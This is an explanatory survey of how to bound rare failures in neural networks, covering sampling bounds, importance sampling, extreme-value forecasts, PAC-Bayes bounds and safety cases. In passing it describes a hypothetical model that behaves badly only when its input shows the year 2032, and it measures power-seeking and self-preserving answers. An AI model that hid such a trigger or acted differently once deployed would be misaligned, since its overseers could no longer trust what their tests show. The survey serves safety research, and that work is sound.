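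Networks could have the same problem. Suppose a network contains 10,000 mechanisms, and its answer to a request depends on five of them. An average over all 10,000 reveals little about those five, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of five to check. The repetition skill in Pythia depended largely on a few attention heads, which suggests that some real behaviours also depend on a small number of mechanisms.

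People who make this objection usually regard complex agents as computationally irreducible. They accept that coarse models can give robust predictions, but only narrow ones. In biology, for example, Fisher's principle predicts that most species have about equal numbers of male and female offspring, but it doesn't predict their other traits. They therefore prefer simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions available to an AI system. The comparison with biology is only an analogy, though, and nobody has measured whether large networks are predictable in this limited way.

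### What defenders of coarse descriptions can reply

The BERT result is evidence against one cutoff, not against coarse-graining in general. Greenspan and colleagues name a badly chosen scale as a possible cause of failure. They define a feature's relevance by its influence on a chosen behaviour, so a small singular value that affects alignment would count as relevant if alignment were the chosen behaviour. This definition answers the objection only for behaviours someone has thought to include.

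Some evidence also suggests that networks tolerate a lot of damage. If the output depended delicately on every weight, training would probably not work well. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), researchers shortened models and then trained them to turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. Removing up to 30–40% of the model raised the final training loss only slightly. But since the training came after the removal, the experiment doesn't show that any particular behaviour of the original model survived.

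Staats and colleagues found that a network's robustness to losing its smallest singular values depends on how it learned. They trained two small image networks, one in the usual way and one in the lazy regime, where weights barely change. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values hardly affected the normally trained network but significantly reduced the lazy one's accuracy. If fine-tuning is close to linear, as some evidence suggests, it may resemble the lazy case. Features learned in pretraining could then survive coarse-graining better than behaviour added later, which often includes behaviour from safety training.

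A change that takes few numbers to describe is also easier to bound. The 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues trained can encode at most 2²⁰⁸ different updates. If someone fixes this set in advance and tests it on n independent problems, a standard result says that, with 95% confidence, accuracy on new problems from the same source falls below training accuracy by at most

√((208 × log 2 + log 20) / 2n)

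For the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, this bound is about 10 percentage points. The smallest ordinary LoRA update for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about three million numbers, and the same formula then gives a bound far above 100 points. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of tiny update to get tight bounds by a related method. Such bounds cover average accuracy on the task, not the update's effect on the model's other behaviour, and they would not be valid if the model had seen the problems in pretraining.

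Networks are easier to test than gases because anyone with the weights can change them and run the network again. A researcher can therefore test a proposed cutoff by altering only the detail it discards. Random alterations would be a poor test, because in the example with 10,000 components they would almost always change the output by about 1 and miss the possible change of 100. An optimiser that searched for the most harmful combination of alterations could find that larger change, but if the search found nothing, a harmful combination might still exist.

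## Which guarantees follow, and which do not

A search that finds no harmful inputs does not prove that the untested inputs are safe. But if testers draw inputs at random and see no failures, they can put an upper limit on how often the model is likely to fail in similar use.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that N independent trials contain no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about exp(−pN) when p is small. This drops to 5% when pN = log 20, which is almost exactly 3. After N trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

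failure rate < 3/N

The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 3/N, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time.

If a test of one million inputs finds no failures, it bounds the failure rate at three in a million. One billion uses could still produce up to about 3,000 failures. Lowering that bound to one expected failure would take three billion trials with no failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a similar example. Suppose one in every 100 million prompts can usually get a chat model to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include about 100.

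The rule applies to a network of any size, and the testers don't need its weights. But it assumes that the trials are independent, that someone recognises every failure, and that real use resembles the test. A test of English prompts in March gives no bound for French prompts, or for new kinds of prompts that users write in June.

A model can also behave differently in use than in a test with identical prompts, because language models generate text by random sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3%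 to 17.9%.

Some of this rise could come from mistakes by the model that judged the answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make them. If the judge wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 samples. Measuring very rare failures therefore requires a judge that makes errors less often than the failures occur.

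### Drawing from a more dangerous distribution

Importance sampling can estimate probabilities far below 1/N. Testers draw inputs from a different distribution in which failures are common, then multiply each failure by

probability of the input in normal use / probability of the input in the test

and average over all the draws. The average is correct in expectation for any test distribution that can produce every failing input.

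The network with weights 3 and 4 outputs more than 25 about once in 3.5 million normal inputs. If the testers centre the bell curves for x₁ and x₂ on 3 and 4 instead of zero, half the outputs exceed 25, and each of these counts as exp(12.5 − 3x₁ − 4x₂) instead of 1. A thousand draws give the probability to within about 7.5%. Plain sampling would need about 600 million draws for the same precision.

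This works because the formula shows where the large outputs are. If the testers had moved the inputs in the wrong direction, they would probably have seen no large outputs and estimated the probability as zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways of estimating such probabilities for three transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random token strings of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's top choice for the next token. For each model and kind of input, they selected up to 256 tokens whose probability of being the top choice, measured with 4.3 billion samples, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling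 would almost always give an estimate of zero.

One version of importance sampling uses gradients to find tokens that make the target more likely, and raises the probability of sampling each one separately. A second version changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that jointly make the target more likely.

Another method, activation extrapolation, doesn't search for failing inputs. Its best version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's last internal activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, which can be counted by sorting instead of checking each one. A simpler version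 fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

The table gives the average loss of each method, where lower is better. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − log(p/q) − 1. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
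| Bell-curve fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, but none of the methods was accurate. Many raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The scores are therefore better than they would be in a real application, where those probabilities would not be available.

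In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and so returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zero estimates but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because it treats uncorrelated activations as independent, which they need not be.

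They added a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It draws activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and varies them, and repeats the selection. If each round keeps half, thirty rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition but varied more. Some were much too low because the fitted distribution didn't match the real activations.

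Which method did best depended on the loss. With roughly equal penalties for errors in both directions, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it for that reason, even though it is less accurate.

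Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from models with up to 14 billion weights. For a fixed request, they added a vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from this altered model, and reweighted them. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far smaller, but they checked them against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a probability of one in a billion.

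### When no search can find the input

Importance sampling has to find failing inputs, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Treating the function as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of a chosen 256-bit output, even though finding an input that produces that output is infeasible.

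*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a safety version of this problem, in which a model behaves well unless its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other inconsistencies, such as the wrong president. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't get right, so that at least a few of the articles would be convincing. An estimator that uses the weights might identify three neurons that trigger the bad behaviour when all are active. It could then estimate the probability that all three are active without a sample in which this happens.

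Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which they find failing inputs and train on them. Activation extrapolation would let them reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in it despite its lower accuracy. No existing method comes close to handling the 2032 example. The cumulant method that gave good estimates of rare events works only on random networks.

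### Forecasting from the worst results of a test

Another approach extrapolates from near-failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt an elicitation probability p, the probability that an answer to it shows a particular behaviour. A prompt can have a p of 0.03% even if every sampled answer was harmless. They convert p into the score s = −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line:

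log(fraction of prompts scoring above s) = as + b

Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among many more prompts. The idea comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the distribution of the largest of many random draws approaches one of three types. One of these, the Gumbel type, gives a straight line here.

On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the factor is two and −log p is 8 for the worst of 1,000 prompts (a probability of 0.03%), the forecast is 1.8% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 14% for the worst of 100,000.

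Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. They forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. In most of the experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

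The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions were more accurate, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability itself.

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method can fail even when the first assumption holds. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the other kinds and the forecast is too low. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that an answer began with an offensive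 word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion weights.

They propose training the model itself to make the forecasts accurate. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. A model trained against a risk score might fail in ways that the score doesn't measure, such as revealing the password later in its answer. None of the 8,064 longer answers checked from each trained model with 4 billion weights revealed the password. If we treat these as independent trials, the 3/N rule bounds the leak rate at about 0.04% for the prompts in the check. They trained models of at most 8 billion weights.

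### Bounds from the training data

Developers have far more training data than test data, but a low training loss may only show that a network has memorised its examples. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, someone chooses a distribution P over possible weights. Training then produces a distribution Q, which may depend on the data in any way. If the loss is always between 0 and 1 and the n training examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ

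average loss on new examples ≤ average training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

for every Q at once. Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the distribution from P. The probability 1 − δ refers to the random choice of training examples, and the guarantee also requires new examples from the same source.

With a million examples, a divergence of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.022, so the loss on new examples is at most 2.2 percentage points above the training loss.

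For a single network, Q puts all its probability on one set of weights, and the divergence is −log of the probability that P gave to those weights. This is large for a network that takes many bits to describe. For a billion 16-bit weights, the divergence is about 11 billion if P treats all their values as equally likely. With a billion independent training documents, the last term would be 2.4. Such a bound is called vacuous, because the loss can't exceed 1. Compressing the network to 1% of that size would reduce the term to 0.24.

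Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in 2023, for models about the size of GPT-2. In 2024 they extended such bounds to Llama 2 with 70 billion weights by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the later bounds apply to new next tokens drawn after contexts in the training data, not to new contexts. In the 2026 bounds for reinforcement learning, the divergence stays small because only a tiny update is trained.

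A bound on average loss limits rare harm only weakly. If the loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, one disastrous answer in a million adds at most a millionth to the average. The loss could instead be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, but a bound of 2.2% would still allow 22 million harmful answers in a billion uses. If the training examples produced no harmful answers, a sharper version of the theorem lowers that number to about one million.

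If the finished network made no errors on a million new examples, the bound would fall to 3,000. The PAC-Bayes bound is weaker because it is calculated from the examples the network was trained on, and has to allow for that. But it needs no separate test data, so it is most useful where new examples are scarce.

### Inputs that someone chose

All these bounds apply to a particular distribution of inputs. If conditions change so that no input becomes more than r times as likely as in the test, the failure rate can rise at most r-fold. With a bound of three in a million and an r of 1,000, the new bound is 0.3%, which allows about three million failures in a billion uses. An attacker who finds one failing input can use it every time, which makes r too large for the bound to be useful.

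Adversarial examples show how easy this can be. Image classifiers get almost all ordinary pictures in CIFAR-10 right, but they make many more mistakes when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, which people barely notice. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of 74% under such attacks, with a classifier trained specifically to resist them.

Language models can fail without an attacker. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability was about one in a million. For the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, which had essentially the same meaning, it was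 19%. Testing only the original request would have given almost no warning of this.

They also used extreme-value theory to forecast the risk from unseen rewordings, and the forecasts matched the results well. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the test set and the forecast set. Schwarzer and Niekum made a harder test in the password game by fitting the forecast only to the mildest kind of prompt, and the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

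Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in deployment. If this distribution makes the real inputs up to a trillion times less likely, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand in deployment requires a rate of at most 10⁻¹⁵ under the wide distribution. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ trials without a failure to establish that bound. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, or the model might meet it by accident on strange inputs.

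### The guarantees compared

The table lists the guarantees from this and earlier sections.

| Type | What is random | What is assumed | What follows | Largest system so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over all inputs in a set | Nothing | Correct property, arithmetic and verifier | The property holds for every input in the set | Image classifier with 138 million weights, for small changes to its inputs |
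| Sampling bound | Test inputs and sampled answers | Independent trials that resemble use, and a reliable judge | Failure rate below 3/N at 95% confidence | Any model that someone can run |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Training examples, and weights if Q is spread out | P chosen before the data, and new examples from the same source | Bound on average loss | Compressed language model with 70 billion weights |
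| Extreme-value forecast | Test prompts | Test resembles use, and the line stays straight | An estimate of the worst prompt, with no guaranteed accuracy | Language models with 32 billion weights, with forecasts too low |
| Mechanistic estimate | Inputs, and weights in the proof | Wide network with random weights | Small average error over such networks | Random networks 256 units wide, and trained networks with about 32 weights |
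| Ensemble prediction | Initial weights and order of data | The network is a typical draw | Average or typical value for a training recipe | Calculated for two-layer networks with 5,000 hidden units, measured for models with 1.3 billion weights |
| Coarse description with bounded error | Discarded detail, in the probabilistic version | Separation of scales | A chosen behaviour changes by at most ε | None |

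Only a proof covers inputs chosen by an adversary, and it covers only inputs within its stated set. The methods that work on the largest models rely on randomness in the inputs or training data. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* aims for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" of when fine detail can be left out of a coarse description. A diagnostic would detect some failures without ruling out others.

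Combining exact and statistical guarantees can help. A developer might prove that a model can't make payments above a limit, test how often it makes smaller unauthorised ones, and multiply that rate by the limit to bound the expected loss. That bound would still depend on the test resembling actual use, but even if the test didn't, no single payment could exceed the limit.

### The evidence that developers publish

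Developers usually publish a system card with a new model. It mainly reports measured rates, such as the proportion of harmful requests the model refused, along with the results of red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke failures. Readers can turn zero failures into a 3/N bound on the failure rate only if the card gives the number of trials, N, and the testers chose the inputs at random. Red-teamers choose unusual inputs, so their failure rates don't estimate the rate in normal use, and finding no failures puts no numerical bound on it.

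A safety case also states why the evidence should be enough. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) describe safety cases as structured arguments, often based on evaluations, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of argument: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

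Someone who argues that a model can't do something dangerous needs evidence that the testers brought out its full abilities, because a low success rate isn't enough if better instructions would raise it. Someone who argues that a capable model is trustworthy needs evidence about its behaviour on inputs the tests didn't include, where the statistical guarantees are weakest.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketch a safety case that accepts some failures. A model is trained to be honest by debating another copy of itself. The case, which is not a proof about a particular network's weights, requires that the model has become good at debating, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays so in deployment, and that the deployment can tolerate some errors. Such a case could therefore use an average-case guarantee for an assistant whose mistakes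 do little harm and can be reversed, but not for one that could cause a disaster in a single step.

### Whether to demand proof

David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) consider such evidence insufficient for the most capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in the modelled world. The verifier can prove an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of proving that harm is impossible. The proposal is therefore less absolute than Tegmark and Omohundro's demand for proof, and the two sides of the dispute are closer than they first appear.

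Critics mostly attack the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the physical world. To prove that an AI system won't harm people, someone would need an accurate model of human bodies and societies, as well as detailed knowledge of their current state, and nobody has either. A proof also wouldn't cover a danger that the model omitted. Even with a perfect verifier, people could therefore check only by observation whether the model matches the world.

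Supporters of statistical assurance add that engineers have never had proofs of this kind. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be extremely improbable, meaning a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. No one has proved that an aircraft meets this standard in every possible situation, yet airliners are very safe.

But nobody establishes that figure by testing alone either. The 3/N rule would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate such reliability in life-critical software. Engineers justify very low failure probabilities by combining measurements with an argument about the design. For example, if three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, independently of one another, all three fail in the same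 hour about once in a billion hours.

The argument depends heavily on the systems failing independently. If a shared cause disables all three once in a million hours, the combined failure rate is about a thousand times higher than the calculated rate. Three copies of one neural network have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail makes all three fail unless random sampling makes their outputs differ. Networks trained from different seeds may share fewer failures, but they learned from the same data, and attacks on one model often work on others.

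People also rarely try to exploit weaknesses in aircraft parts to make them fail. The engineering comparison therefore supports statistical assurance most strongly where failures are independent, conditions stay close to those tested, and no one benefits from causing a failure. A language model open to the public doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions.

Developers can still get closer to guarantees for parts of a deployment by limiting what the model may do, having people or dissimilar systems check its actions, and stopping it when inputs look unusual. Some of these controls, such as a payment limit, are ordinary software that is small enough to verify. Nobody can prove in the same way that the network's advice to a customer is harmless, because harmful advice has no formal definition.
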